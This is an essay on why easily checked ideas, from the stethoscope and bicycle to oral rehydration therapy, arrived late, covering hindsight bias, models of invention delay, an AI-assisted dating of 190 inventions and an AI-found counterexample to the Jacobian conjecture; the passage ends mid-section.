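# Why Easily Checked Ideas Can Go Undiscovered for Decades

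## What it means for an idea to be easy to check and late

An idea is easy to check if, once someone states it, people can find out with little time or effort whether it is correct or useful. Some such ideas arrived decades or centuries later than they could have, even though capable people were already working on the problems they solve. In 1816 the French physician René Laennec needed to listen to a young woman's heart but thought it improper to lay his ear on her chest. He rolled a quire of paper into a tube, put one end over her heart and the other to his ear, and heard the beats more clearly than he ever had with his bare ear. Trying this first stethoscope took about a minute.

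The American physician Austin Flint quoted Laennec's own account of the story in *The Life and Labors of Laennec* (1859). Whether the stethoscope was late, and whether it was easy to check, depends on what one counts.

### Finding and checking

Finding an idea can take far more work than checking it. The psychologists Hom and Ciaramitaro called a paper *GTIDHNIHS*, which is an anagram of an English word. Its nine letters, two of which occur twice, have 9!/(2! × 2!) = 90,720 different orderings. A reader who already has the right one can confirm it in seconds by ticking off the letters, but anyone else has to search for it. The orderings make up the search space, the set of candidates that contains the answer. People try common endings and likely pairs of letters rather than every ordering, so the effort depends on their habits as well as on the size of the space.

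Checks also vary in how much time, money and effort they take. Calculations and proofs are the easiest. Anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. Simple experiments, such as holding a paper tube to a chest, come next. The hardest checks are trials that take years, or that need hundreds of patients or a working factory. The time a check takes also limits how many ideas a researcher can try. A researcher who can test a guess in a minute can make thousands of bad guesses, while one who runs two-year tests one at a time will get through about twenty in a forty-year career.

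Laennec's discovery needed both a quick experiment and a long trial. He could tell at once that the tube carried sound. The claim that particular sounds indicate particular diseases was much bigger, and he spent two years on it at the Necker hospital in Paris before he published. *Brain Tuberculosis*, a history of that disease, describes how he compared what he heard in patients' lungs with what he found in bodies after death. A committee of the Academy of Sciences examined his work in 1818. According to Flint, its three members could vouch that they heard the heart distinctly through the instrument, but they would say only that Laennec was probably correct about the diagnostic signs.

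"Easily checked" describes a claim, and a single invention can contain several claims. In the case of the stethoscope, a doctor could have verified in a minute only that the tube worked. Even that check had to wait for people willing to do it. A British reviewer of *Clinique Medicale, ou Choix d'Observations recueillies à la Clinique de M. Lerminier* (1825) admitted to having first found the idea of a physician gravely listening at the end of a piece of wood ludicrous, but was persuaded by reading Laennec's book.

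### Four dates

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls ideas that arrive late "ideas behind their time". In *Ideas Behind Their Time*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, he contrasts them with ideas ahead of their time, such as Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computing engine, and ideas of their time, such as calculus and the telephone, which more than one person came up with at about the same time. One of his examples of a late idea is the randomised clinical trial. *RCTs* (2010), by Innovations for Poverty Action, quotes a passage in which he says he could imagine Aristotle or one of Aristotle's students proposing such trials.

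Measuring how late an idea is requires two dates, and a typical idea has at least four: when it becomes possible, when someone has it, when someone shows that it works, which may take a while, and when it comes into wide use. An idea becomes possible once its last prerequisite exists. A prerequisite is a material, tool, fact or demand without which the idea could not have worked or nobody would have wanted it. The discovery lag runs from the date when people could first have found the idea and made it work to the date when somebody did. Slow adoption comes afterwards and has its own causes.

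On this scheme, the stethoscope can look very late or very prompt, depending on the starting date. *The History and Evolution of the Stethoscope* (Choudry, Stead and colleagues, 2022) traces the first reference to breath sounds to an Egyptian papyrus of about 1500 BCE, more than three thousand years before Laennec invented the instrument in 1816. The delay is 120 years if we count instead from a clear statement of need. The prize essay *A History of the Improvements Which Practical Medicine Has Derived from Auscultation* recalls that in 1696 the Roman physician Giorgio Baglivi lamented how hard it was to cure diseases of the lungs and how much harder to recognise them. After the invention, progress was quick. Laennec read his memoir to the Academy in 1818, his book followed a little over a year later, and doctors all over Europe could get a stethoscope in the 1820s.

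The computer mouse took about three decades to come into wide use after someone had the idea. Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long to Move From Concept to Commercial Success* (2013) dates its invention to 1963, its first demonstration to 1968, its arrival on a personal computer to 1984 and its wide adoption to the early 1990s. The computer scientist Bill Buxton regards thirty years as typical for a breakthrough in computing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks considers mass deployment separately and estimates that it takes twenty years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy. If "late" meant slow to reach wide use, it would describe nearly every idea and so would not be a useful distinction.

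### What a claim of lateness has to show

Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, proposed rules of evidence for such claims in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, on his blog The Roots of Progress. One rule is to name the exact version of the invention, because a description as loose as "an engine that uses steam" can't be given a date. The aeolipile described by Hero of Alexandria, which people sometimes cite to say that ancient Rome had the steam engine, is a small device that spins when steam escapes from it. Thomas Newcomen's eighteenth-century engine drove a piston and was big enough to fill its own shed. According to an analysis Crawford found, James Watt's later engine had a quarter of a million times the torque, or turning force, of Hero's device.

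Crawford also wants anyone who claims that an invention could have come much earlier to examine every part, material and manufacturing process, and rule out each as the cause of the delay. He had failed to do this himself when he described the wooden forerunner of the bicycle as a product of ancient materials. Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which are much newer and may have been essential. The invention also has to be practical. Light bulbs existed before Thomas Edison's, but they needed expensive materials such as platinum or burned out too soon, so Crawford counts them as prototypes.

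The opposite claim, that something could not have come sooner, also needs evidence. Crawford's model case is the computer. Demand was strong, and several groups had built slower machines. The vacuum tube made the ENIAC of 1945 about 600 times as fast as the electromechanical Harvard Mark I at division and over 2,000 times as fast at multiplication. Crawford is therefore confident that no practical computer could have preceded the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907, but the ENIAC came 38 years after that. He thinks early tubes may have been too unreliable for some of that time, but allows that only an insight may have been missing.

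Crawford doesn't expect inventions to appear as soon as they become possible. A gap of a decade or more between a key technology and a product on sale doesn't surprise him, nor does a gap of two or three decades when the starting point is a scientific discovery. He expects longer gaps in poorer, smaller or less educated societies. Long gaps surprise him most when the benefit to a major industry was obvious. By the time he wrote *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (2022), he was asking whether each wait was abnormal before looking for a cause.

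Before he looked up the torque figure, he already doubted the aeolipile because Newcomen and Watt were smart people working hard on the problem, and he thought so simple a solution could not have escaped them. His hunch about steam engines turned out well, but the reasoning is somewhat suspect as a general rule. It assumes the answer to the question at issue by treating the fact that nobody found a simple idea as evidence that the idea doesn't work. His argument instead depends on the measured difference in torque.

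Under Crawford's rules, the stethoscope is a less clear case than it first appears. Its materials are ancient, and Tabarrok lists it among the inventions furthest behind their time. But Flint held that physicians could have discovered all of Laennec's signs with the bare ear, and that the tube did not intensify sound as Laennec supposed. Choudry and colleagues disagree, and describe the sound through the tube as noticeably clearer. If Flint is right, the late idea was the systematic study of chest sounds, which required a large number of hospital patients and the freedom to perform autopsies on those who died. Hippocrates had described listening to the chest, but according to *The Stethoscope* (1910), Laennec admitted that he had once thought the passage was one of Hippocrates' mistakes.

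### Why finished ideas look simple

The anagram spells "hindsight". Hom and Ciaramitaro found that people who saw the answers to anagrams judged them easier than people who had worked on them. This is an example of hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable or obvious it was beforehand. Anyone listing ideas that somebody should have had sooner risks the same bias, because they always know the answer.

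Some of the most relevant experiments come from patent law, where an invention does not qualify for a patent if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel 2006), law students read about a problem and the existing technology, then judged whether a solution would be obvious. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual coaching. Among students who were not told the solution, 24% thought one would be obvious, compared with 76% of those who also read the solution, a ball with the finger positions marked on it. For a second invention, a fishing lure with salt in the plastic, the figures were 23% and 59%.

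Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, were not persuaded that this was bias. Mandel had asked the two groups different questions, one about "a solution" and the other about the particular solution. His students also had very little information, so the answer may have been a reasonable clue to how hard the problem was. And a gap between two groups does not show which group is closer to the truth. In Lunney and Johnson's own experiment, about a better toothbrush, 48% of the group who had seen no solution called a solution obvious, compared with 70% of the group who had seen it. They showed another group four candidate solutions and explained that only one, which they did not identify, had been patented. In that group, 38% found the patented one obvious, which was not statistically different from the group who had seen no solution.

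That result fits a simple account of the bias. The reader sees the finished idea alone, whereas the searcher saw it among many rivals, most of which looked about as good. The reader also learns from the solution which earlier knowledge was relevant. But the experiment doesn't establish this account. Ninety per cent of the students called the first candidate on the list obvious and 6% the last, so the order of presentation evidently mattered. When students wrote down their own proposals before seeing the list, the share who called the real solution obvious rose back to 58%.

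The wider evidence on hindsight bias is also mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that two of three attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's founding 1975 experiment failed. There is better support for a study closer to this subject, on how people judge the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of it, with 608 participants, which found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Hartmut Blank and colleagues which concludes that researchers have overestimated how general the bias is. The bias probably affects how people judge research findings, but less than Mandel's percentages suggest.

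The development of oral rehydration therapy, a drink of water, salt and sugar used to treat cholera, looks straightforward only in retrospect (Sachar and Hirschhorn 2019, *The frog skin that saved fifty million lives*). Doctors had treated cholera with intravenous fluid since 1830, according to *The forgotten pandemic*, but sterile fluid and needles were scarce in epidemics, so they badly wanted something patients could drink. Salt water by mouth had failed. The leading theories held that cholera destroyed the lining of the gut or poisoned its means of absorbing sodium, and under either theory a drink seemed hopeless. Then in 1962 Robert Crane showed that the gut needs sodium to absorb glucose. David Sachar, using a technique he had learned on frog skins, measured voltages in the intestines of patients in Dhaka and found that the intestines still absorbed sodium, and absorbed more of it when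 he added glucose. The first clinical applications came in 1968, according to *Using Oral Rehydration Therapy (ORT) in the Community*.

The sugar and salt drink came well over a century late if we count from 1830, and six years after Crane's paper. It would have worked in 1830 whether or not anyone understood sodium transport, so Crane's finding was not strictly a prerequisite, but it changed which experiment seemed worth running on a dying patient.

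### The question in alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including those more capable than the people overseeing them, pursue what their developers and users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a field can take decades to find even a simple, practical solution. They think mistakes with a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone, so they want developers to stop rather than look for the answer by trial and error.

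Others hope that many more researchers, possibly including machines, will soon find simple solutions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI agents that run code and delegate hours of work, and reports that the length of task they can reliably complete doubles about every four months. This applies to AI research in general, and alignment may be harder to hand over. Crawford's account of invention partly supports the hope. He treats discovery as a random process in which the wait shortens as the motive grows stronger and more people are in a position to try. How much it shortens depends on whether the newcomers explore new areas and whether they can tell a good idea from a bad one without a trial that takes years.

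## How long inventions waited, and what held them up

Crawford measures an invention's wait from the time it passes two gates: it is technically possible, and there is a market for it. An invention may become possible through a scientific discovery (there could be no antibiotics before the germ theory of disease), a component such as the internal combustion engine for aeroplanes, a material such as cheap steel girders for skyscrapers, or a way of machining parts precisely enough. A market means that somebody will pay what the invention costs. Without a market, an invention doesn't catch on and may never be recorded. Crawford's example is the Korean press with movable type, which came before Gutenberg's.

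Once both gates are open, somebody still has to get the idea, care enough to work on it full time with no certain reward, find money and help, and keep going through early failures. Crawford names four things that affect how quickly this happens: the amount of research effort, how fast researchers communicate, the size of the market, and whether society disapproves of the work, as it did of labour-saving devices in the 1600s and birth control in the 1900s. He compares the process to a gas, which behaves regularly as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Research effort is like the gas's temperature, and the market is like pressure in one direction.

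On this view, a wait of many years is normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything older. He isn't surprised by the fifty-odd years between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's, or by the more than ten years between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin in mould and the drug that Howard Florey's laboratory made from it. An idea would count as neglected only if it waited much longer than was normal for its period with both gates open, and famous cases that clearly did are surprisingly hard to find.

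### Waits with something missing

When Crawford (2019) first asked why nobody built a bicycle before the nineteenth century, he thought it was a simple machine that needed no science. People had wanted something like it since at least the early 1400s, when the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a carriage driven by its passenger. In 1696 the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam published the problem along with another inventor's solution, in which one person steered while a second worked large treadles. A vehicle of this kind reached six miles an hour in 1774, and Jean-Pierre Blanchard built one that went a dozen miles from Paris to Versailles. The inventors were all trying to build carriages, and Crawford presumes that the results were too big and heavy to be practical.

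Karl von Drais, a baron whose job as forest master in Baden left him time to tinker, also began with four wheels, in 1813. In 1817 he built a two-wheeled machine that a single rider pushed along with his feet, at up to 12 miles an hour. Crawford describes this step as building a mechanical horse instead of a mechanical carriage. Pedals followed by the 1860s, the huge front wheel of the penny-farthing around 1870, John Starley's successful chain-driven model in 1885 and John Dunlop's inflatable tyres in 1888. People bought the penny-farthing even though it threw riders forward if it stopped suddenly, partly because the big wheel smoothed out bumps. Crawford infers that the inflatable tyre was crucial to any better design. He also thinks it plausible that good-quality chains and gears could not be made small and light until metalworking had advanced.

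He rejected bad roads and competition from horses as explanations. Roads improved after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists campaigned for better ones, and a bicycle cost less than a horse and needed no feed. In 2019 he still thought the deepest causes were economic and cultural. By 2022 the bicycle's late arrival no longer surprised him, and he thought materials, manufacturing and the size of the market explained it fairly well. That seems right for the comfortable bicycle of the late 1880s, but less clearly so for Drais's wooden running machine, which nobody seems to have tried to build earlier and whose only known modern part was its brass bearings.

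The surgical mask is a clearer example of a missing prerequisite, because people had tied cloth over their faces against disease long before surgeons did so to protect patients. *Making the medical mask* (Schlich and Strasser, 2022) traces how surgeons came to adopt it. Joseph Lister proposed in 1867 that germs caused wound infections and set out to kill them with carbolic acid, which he even sprayed into the air. He went on operating in his old frock coat and never mentioned masks. In the 1880s surgeons in German-speaking countries switched to keeping germs out of the wound altogether. With this approach the smallest lapse could infect a patient, so they began looking for lapses.

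Carl Flügge, a professor of hygiene in Breslau, grew bacteria from the droplets that people give off when they cough, sneeze or talk. In 1897 his colleague Johannes Mikulicz tied a piece of gauze over his nose, mouth and beard to operate. Mikulicz's assistant, Wilhelm Hübener, then tested the gauze. He had colleagues rinse their mouths with a harmless bacterium that forms bright red colonies and count aloud to 550 over a culture plate. The colony counts showed that it took two layers of gauze to stop the bacteria. The thirty years from Lister to Mikulicz are about what Crawford's model predicts, and the germ theory had to come first, since without it nobody had a reason to think that a healthy surgeon's breath was dangerous. Photographs suggest that most surgeons did not wear masks consistently until the mid-1930s. Hübener's experiment was quick because it tested only whether gauze stops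 bacteria. It was harder to find out whether masks helped patients, and the Austrian surgeon Alexander Fraenkel objected in 1898 that wounds very often healed perfectly with enormous numbers of germs in them.

Naval flags looked to Crawford like a similar puzzle. They are simple and useful in war, yet fleets did not send messages with them until the late 1700s. He decided there was much less to explain once he learned that sailors needed telescopes to make out the details of distant flags, a point he credits to an essay by the historian Anton Howes. But in *Or, Why wasn't the Telegraph Invented Earlier?* Howes says he is not convinced that telescopes were the main constraint. The Byzantine navy of the ninth century had none, and its admirals gave at least eight tactical commands by tilting, shaking, moving or changing a standard. The telescope arrived in 1608, but in the 1670s English admirals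 still used signal flags mostly to call captains aboard for their orders. French officers began to develop a more flexible system only in the 1740s.

A lack of telescopes can therefore explain, at most, the wait before 1608. The rest of the wait may have been because admirals wanted to send few messages. According to Naval Gazing's *Signalling Part 1* (2019), the Greek flagship at the battle of Salamis raised an oar with a red flag on it to tell the fleet to stop luring the Persians in and attack, and for most of the next two thousand years commanders continued to arrange a few signals to suit the plan of the day. Simple tactics would have needed few signals, and according to Howes, the English flag vocabulary didn't begin to grow much until the eighteenth century. Another possibility is that officers were slow to question the system they had. Olex's thesis on signal reform finds that the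 Royal Navy kept one system for nearly a hundred years, until men such as Richard Howe and Richard Kempenfelt began to propose alternatives during the American War of Independence. Olex attributes these proposals to a change in the ethos of the officer corps, influenced by Enlightenment ideals and long experience at sea.

### Waits with nothing obvious missing

Howes has a better example on land. In 1821 the German mathematician and surveyor Carl Friedrich Gauss used two mirrors to direct a beam of sunlight at a distant point. Armies later added a shutter to the device, or made the mirror movable, and flashed coded messages that people could read with the naked eye up to 80 km away. Howes points out that an ancient or medieval scholar could have understood the optics, and that even polished tin plates would have worked over long distances. Spelling out messages was an old idea too. In the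 second century BC Polybius described a system of ten torches, five on the left and five on the right, in which the number raised on each side gave the row and column of a letter on a tablet. Generals would always have had a use for signalling by mirror, at least when the sun was out. Howes concludes that there were too few inventors of any kind, and fewer still who worked on long-distance communication.

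He says the same of the flying shuttle. Weavers used to pass the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, from one hand to the other. In 1733 John Kay put a wooden box on each side of the loom to catch it, and a string with a handle to jerk it across. Howes, in *is innovation in human nature*, quotes the inventor Bennet Woodcroft, who wrote that millions of skilled workmen had woven with an ordinary shuttle for over five thousand years without speeding it up. Kay's trade was wool, England's main industry since the Middle Ages, so the market was enormous. He had no special training or incentive, and angry weavers eventually drove him to France. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was about as simple. It was a wooden box with a wire mesh and a drum with wire teeth, and plantation owners copied it by hand.

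The number of people who would benefit from an idea is a poor guide to how many are looking for it. Most of Woodcroft's millions of workmen probably weren't looking for a better way to weave, so their number makes the failure to find the shuttle sooner look worse than it was. A weaver paid by the piece has cloth to finish, and Howes thinks people who don't innovate often simply haven't thought of doing so.

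General anaesthesia was hard to develop because testing it was dangerous. Hanaoka Seishū, a Japanese surgeon who knew both Chinese herbal medicine and the European surgery introduced by the Dutch, removed a breast cancer under general anaesthesia in 1804. *Gastroenterological surgery in Japan* notes that this was 38 years before the American Crawford Long gave his first ether anaesthetic. Hanaoka had been developing his anaesthetic drink since about 1785, and its main ingredients included the poisonous plants thorn apple and monkshood. His wife volunteered for the experiments and lost her sight. Even the finished drink took two to four hours to act and could leave a patient unconscious for a day. The right recipe is easy to confirm, because anyone can see whether a patient sleeps through an operation, but every wrong recipe tried before it may blind or kill someone. Japan's isolation then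 kept Hanaoka's success from surgeons elsewhere until the 1850s.

The danger explains less of the delay in Europe. Chemists there had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and in 1800 Humphry Davy, who had inhaled nitrous oxide himself, suggested that surgeons might use it to relieve pain. Surgeons took more than forty years to act on his suggestion.

The stethoscope is a stronger candidate for real neglect, because it needed no dangerous experiments or modern materials. The events leading directly to it, though, moved fairly quickly. In the early 1760s, Leopold Auenbrugger introduced percussion, which meant tapping a patient's chest and listening to the sound. According to *Medical Progress*, the profession rejected it until Jean-Nicolas Corvisart revived it some thirty years later. Laennec was Corvisart's pupil, and his lectures convinced Laennec that doctors should learn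 to detect damage inside the body from signs outside it. A fellow student was already putting an ear to patients' chests. Doctors in earlier centuries had sometimes noticed sounds from the body too. A woman physician of Salerno listened to a swollen belly and described a creaking like wind in dead leaves. But *The Stethoscope* finds no evidence that such people regularly listened to make diagnoses, and a creak is of little use to a doctor until enough autopsies have been done to show what it means. If that was the obstacle, doctors would have had little use for the tube for most of history. But in places that allowed autopsies, only habit seems to have stopped earlier physicians from comparing their findings with the sounds they heard.

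The safety pin is about as easy to check as an invention can be. Walter Hunt patented it in New York in 1849. He used a single length of wire, coiled at the bend to make a spring, with a clasp that covers the point. Wire and springs were far older, and Bronze Age and Roman brooches already had a pin, a coiled spring and a catch. Hunt's version added a guard for the finger and a very low price. The idea that came late was therefore a small one, and the wait for cheap machine-made wire may explain part of the delay.

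Randomised trials, which were on Tabarrok's original list, are a better example of an idea that could have come much earlier. In a work published in 1648, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont challenged his rivals to divide several hundred sick people by lot, treat each half differently and count the funerals. Nobody accepted. The trial that made the method standard in medicine, Britain's test of streptomycin against tuberculosis, was published in 1948. Assigning patients at random takes only a coin. Doctors lacked large hospitals for much of that time, and some of the statistics, but neither was missing for the whole three centuries. It is harder to call the idea easily checked, because the result of one randomised trial looks much like the result of any other comparison of patients. Doctors could see that random assignment gives more reliable answers only by reasoning about it,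 or by watching treatments they were confident in fail over many trials.

### Wheels on suitcases

Nearly every discussion of late inventions mentions wheeled luggage. Bernard Sadow patented a suitcase with four small wheels and a pull strap in the United States in 1972, thousands of years after the invention of the wheel. Robert Plath, an airline pilot, invented the upright kind, with two wheels and a long handle, in 1987. The Roots of Progress, Crawford's list of late inventions, includes wheeled luggage among the examples that still need a convincing analysis.

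One common explanation is that travellers with heavy bags used to have porters. Railway stations and docks were full of them, and people who could afford to travel with a lot of luggage could also afford a porter. Air travel then brought many more passengers of modest means into large terminals with long smooth floors and few porters. On this account, the invention lacked a market until around the 1950s or 1960s, and the wait from then was a decade or two.

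Ideas about masculinity may also explain the delay. Sadow recalled that department stores turned him down at first, partly because men were supposed to carry their own bags and their wives'. The writer Katrine Marçal has argued that this expectation, a social stricture in Crawford's terms, held the product back for decades. Inventors had patented luggage with wheels, and wheeled carriers to strap under bags, decades before Sadow, and her explanation fits this better than the one about porters does. If she is right, people had the idea in good time but buyers didn't want it, and the case belongs with slow adoption. The two explanations are compatible, and I know of no measurement that would divide the delay between them.

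Crawford himself doesn't think the question deserves much effort. In The Roots of Progress, he contrasts the suitcase, which offers only convenience, with the cotton gin and the flying shuttle, which were very valuable to major industries.

### Whether any delay could count against the model

Crawford wrote in 2022 that he couldn't immediately think of a gap his model failed to explain. A reader replied that the model seemed impossible to falsify, and so a little less useful, because one could attribute any delay to social context or cultural restrictions.

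This is a serious problem because none of the four factors is quantified and the two gates can be moved. The delay in flag signalling was puzzling until Crawford counted it from the invention of the telescope, although Howes's evidence shows that more than a century of delay remained. The flying shuttle had a large market and used ancient materials, which leaves a shortage of inventive effort as the likely cause of its delay. But the main evidence for that shortage is that people failed to invent things like the flying shuttle. Howes's own theory has the same weakness.

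The solution is to measure the causes separately from the delays. Crawford had suggested this earlier in The Roots of Progress, where he imagined an economics student fitting the model to data to find the inventions that were measurably behind their time. This would require a count of inventors and an estimate of the market for each period, plus a long list of consistently dated inventions, chosen before anyone knew which had been late. Until someone does this, the model is a good checklist of causes to investigate, but it can't establish that a particular wait was unavoidable.

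### Potter's 190 inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, produced something close to that list in May 2026. For each of 190 inventions, he asked Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, how early a skilled team could have built a working example within five years. He asked for an "earliest plausible" date, when such a team might have succeeded, and a "straightforward" date, when it would have had no great difficulty. The gap is the time from either date to the actual invention. Marginal Revolution notes that he put the full prompt and the output for every invention online, so anyone who knows a device's history can check the reasoning about it.

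The aeroplane shows how the method works. Powered flight needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines existed from about 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible time for an aeroplane. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later.

Potter got dates for 166 of the inventions. Of these, 64% arrived within 50 years of the earliest date they were plausibly possible, and 90% within 50 years of the date they became straightforward to invent. Thirty had gaps of more than 100 years, and all but one of those date from before 1900. Medicine was the slowest field. On Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok finds it reassuring that most useful technologies arrive fairly quickly once they are possible. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete were among the most delayed, while canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, were delayed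 somewhat less. Tabarrok asks whether there is a pattern but doesn't offer one.

Counting from the earliest plausible date instead of the straightforward one moves about 43 of the 166 inventions past the fifty-year line. Only about 17 inventions took more than 50 years from the straightforward date, so the thirty long gaps must be measured from the earliest plausible one. The same list can therefore be used to argue that 90% of inventions came within fifty years or that a third came more than fifty years late.

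Medicine advanced slowly, which fits the cases above. New anaesthetics are riskier to test than new looms, because a bad one can kill a patient rather than waste an afternoon. Patients also recover or die for many reasons, so a doctor learns little from one success.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates are an AI model's judgements about events that never happened, so they can't be tested by experiment. They could be wrong in either direction. If the model leaves out some minor part, as Crawford did with the brass bearings, it will put the date of possibility too early and make the gap too long. But most of the model's training text about an invention is history written afterwards, and historians tend to explain an invention by the breakthrough just before it, so the model may put the date of possibility too close to the date of invention. The imaginary team in the question also knows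 from the start that it is building, say, a stethoscope, and doesn't have to think of one. The dates therefore estimate when people could have made an invention, not how hard it was to think of.

Potter requires only a working example, which is a lower standard than Crawford's test of practical use. Roman builders, for example, had concrete and iron, so a skilled team could presumably have made a reinforced concrete beam, but it is unclear whether any Roman would have paid to put that much iron in a wall. Since a working example doesn't need a buyer, Potter can start counting the wait before an invention passes Crawford's second gate. Some of the longest gaps therefore probably include long periods when nobody wanted the invention at the price it would have cost.

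The list also consists of successes, and it ends about 1970. Inventions that people remember tend to have large markets, which attract more searchers, so they probably arrived sooner than the average good idea. Obscure improvements that save a few people some trouble don't get onto such lists, however late they arrive.

The most awkward omission is of ideas that nobody has had yet. An invention can enter the list only after someone has made it, and this removes the slowest ideas from recent periods. Suppose that 100 ideas become possible in 1750, another 100 in 1850 and another 100 in 1940. In every group, people find 50 of the ideas after 20 years, 30 after 100 years and 20 after 200 years. Nothing about discovery changes from one group to the next. A historian who looks back from 1970 will nevertheless see this:

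| Ideas became possible in | Found by 1970 | Average lag of those found | Share of those found that took under 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 100 of 100 | 80 years | 50% |
| 1850 | 80 of 100 | 50 years | 63% |
| 1940 | 50 of 100 | 20 years | 100% |

The average lag is 80 years throughout, but it seems to fall to 20 because the historian can't see the ideas that became possible in 1940 but won't be found until 2040 or 2140.

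Potter's figure of 29 out of 30 is based on inventions grouped by when people made them rather than by when they became possible, which weakens the effect. If the same number of ideas became possible every year, the effect would vanish. But the Industrial Revolution made far more ideas possible than before, which brings it back. Suppose half of all ideas take 20 years to find and half take 200, and that 10 ideas became possible in 1750 and 100 in 1930. In 1950 people would find 50 quick ideas from 1930 and 5 slow ones from 1750, so only 9% of that year's inventions would be slow, although half of all ideas are.

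Some of the improvement since 1900 is surely real, because there are many more researchers and they hear of each other's work much sooner. It is hard to tell how much from a list like this one. Changing a few starting dates could also alter the comparison. Only one invention after 1900 waited more than a century, but the randomised trial and the sugar and salt drink for cholera could be counted too if we chose earlier starting dates for them.

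## Easy to check, hard to hit upon

Potter's dates don't show how hard each invention was to think of. Mathematics is a good place to study that difficulty, because a mathematical idea needs no materials or customers, and once someone states it, others can often check it within a day.

### Problems in NP

Computer scientists have a precise version of the difference between finding and checking. They place a yes-or-no question in the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. One example is whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. If the list has 60 large numbers, someone who has the right selection can prove it with at most 59 additions. Trying every selection would take a computer about 36 years at a billion per second, because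 there are 2^60 of them. Each extra number doubles the work, so a list of 70 would take about 37,000 years.

A better method lists every sum that the first 30 numbers can make, about a billion of them, does the same for the last 30, then sorts both lists and looks for a pair that adds up to the total. That takes minutes. But on 120 numbers it is as slow as the crude method was on 60, and nobody has found a method that stays quick as the list grows. Whether every problem in NP has a quick method is the question of whether P equals NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without any help. Cook notes in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that most people believe P does not equal NP.

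The search for proofs has the same form. "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most a million symbols?" is a question in NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof line by line. Being able to check a proof quickly is no reason to expect to find one quickly. It also doesn't show that any particular proof is hard to find, because NP describes how the work grows over an infinite family of questions, and a single question may be easy to answer.

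### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map is the factor by which it multiplies the size of small regions around each point, with a minus sign if it turns them over. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. Near any point where the determinant isn't zero, the map never sends two different points to the same place.

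In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether this local good behaviour is enough. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, does another polynomial map always undo the first? The conjecture that it does became one of the best-known problems in algebra. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Ludwig Kraus had stated the two-variable version in 1884, and Stephen Smale put the problem on his 1998 list for the next century. To refute it, someone had to find a map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same place. Maps with either property are easy to write down, but a map with both was hard to find.

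On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted one on social media. His friend Akhil Mathew had asked on the night of the football World Cup final whether a counterexample could be found, and Alpöge passed the task to the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026). The map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

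- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Half of the claim can be checked by hand in a few minutes. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an x or a y is zero, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the quantity 1 + xy is −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Since three different points have the same image, the map has no inverse of any kind.

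The other half is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere. This is immediate at the origin, where only the terms z, y and 2x matter. For all other points, Cook calls it a tedious but simple calculus exercise. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it in a few lines of code. By 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had used the proof checker Isabelle to confirm every step of their version, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also showed that the conjecture fails for any larger number of variables, since one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable case is still open.

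Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains why nobody would have found this map by brute force. The map's formulas have degree seven, so the longest product in them has seven factors. The determinant could therefore have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients. All of them except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. A map of degree seven consists of three polynomials with 120 coefficients each, so there are only 360 unknowns. With nearly four times as many equations as unknowns, one would normally expect no solution.

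Blind guessing would be hopeless too. The coefficients in Alpöge's map are all whole numbers between −12 and 12. Even a searcher who knew this in advance would face 25^360 candidates, or about 10^503. Only 16 of the 360 coefficients are not zero, and also knowing that would cut the number to around 10^49. Relabelling the variables gives a few more correct answers, but far too few to help.

### The structure behind the map

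The number of candidates fell sharply once people saw where the map came from. Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation a day after Alpöge's announcement, and he too had found it with AI, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026). Tao then wrote a more elementary account that starts from multiplication on his blog, What's new.

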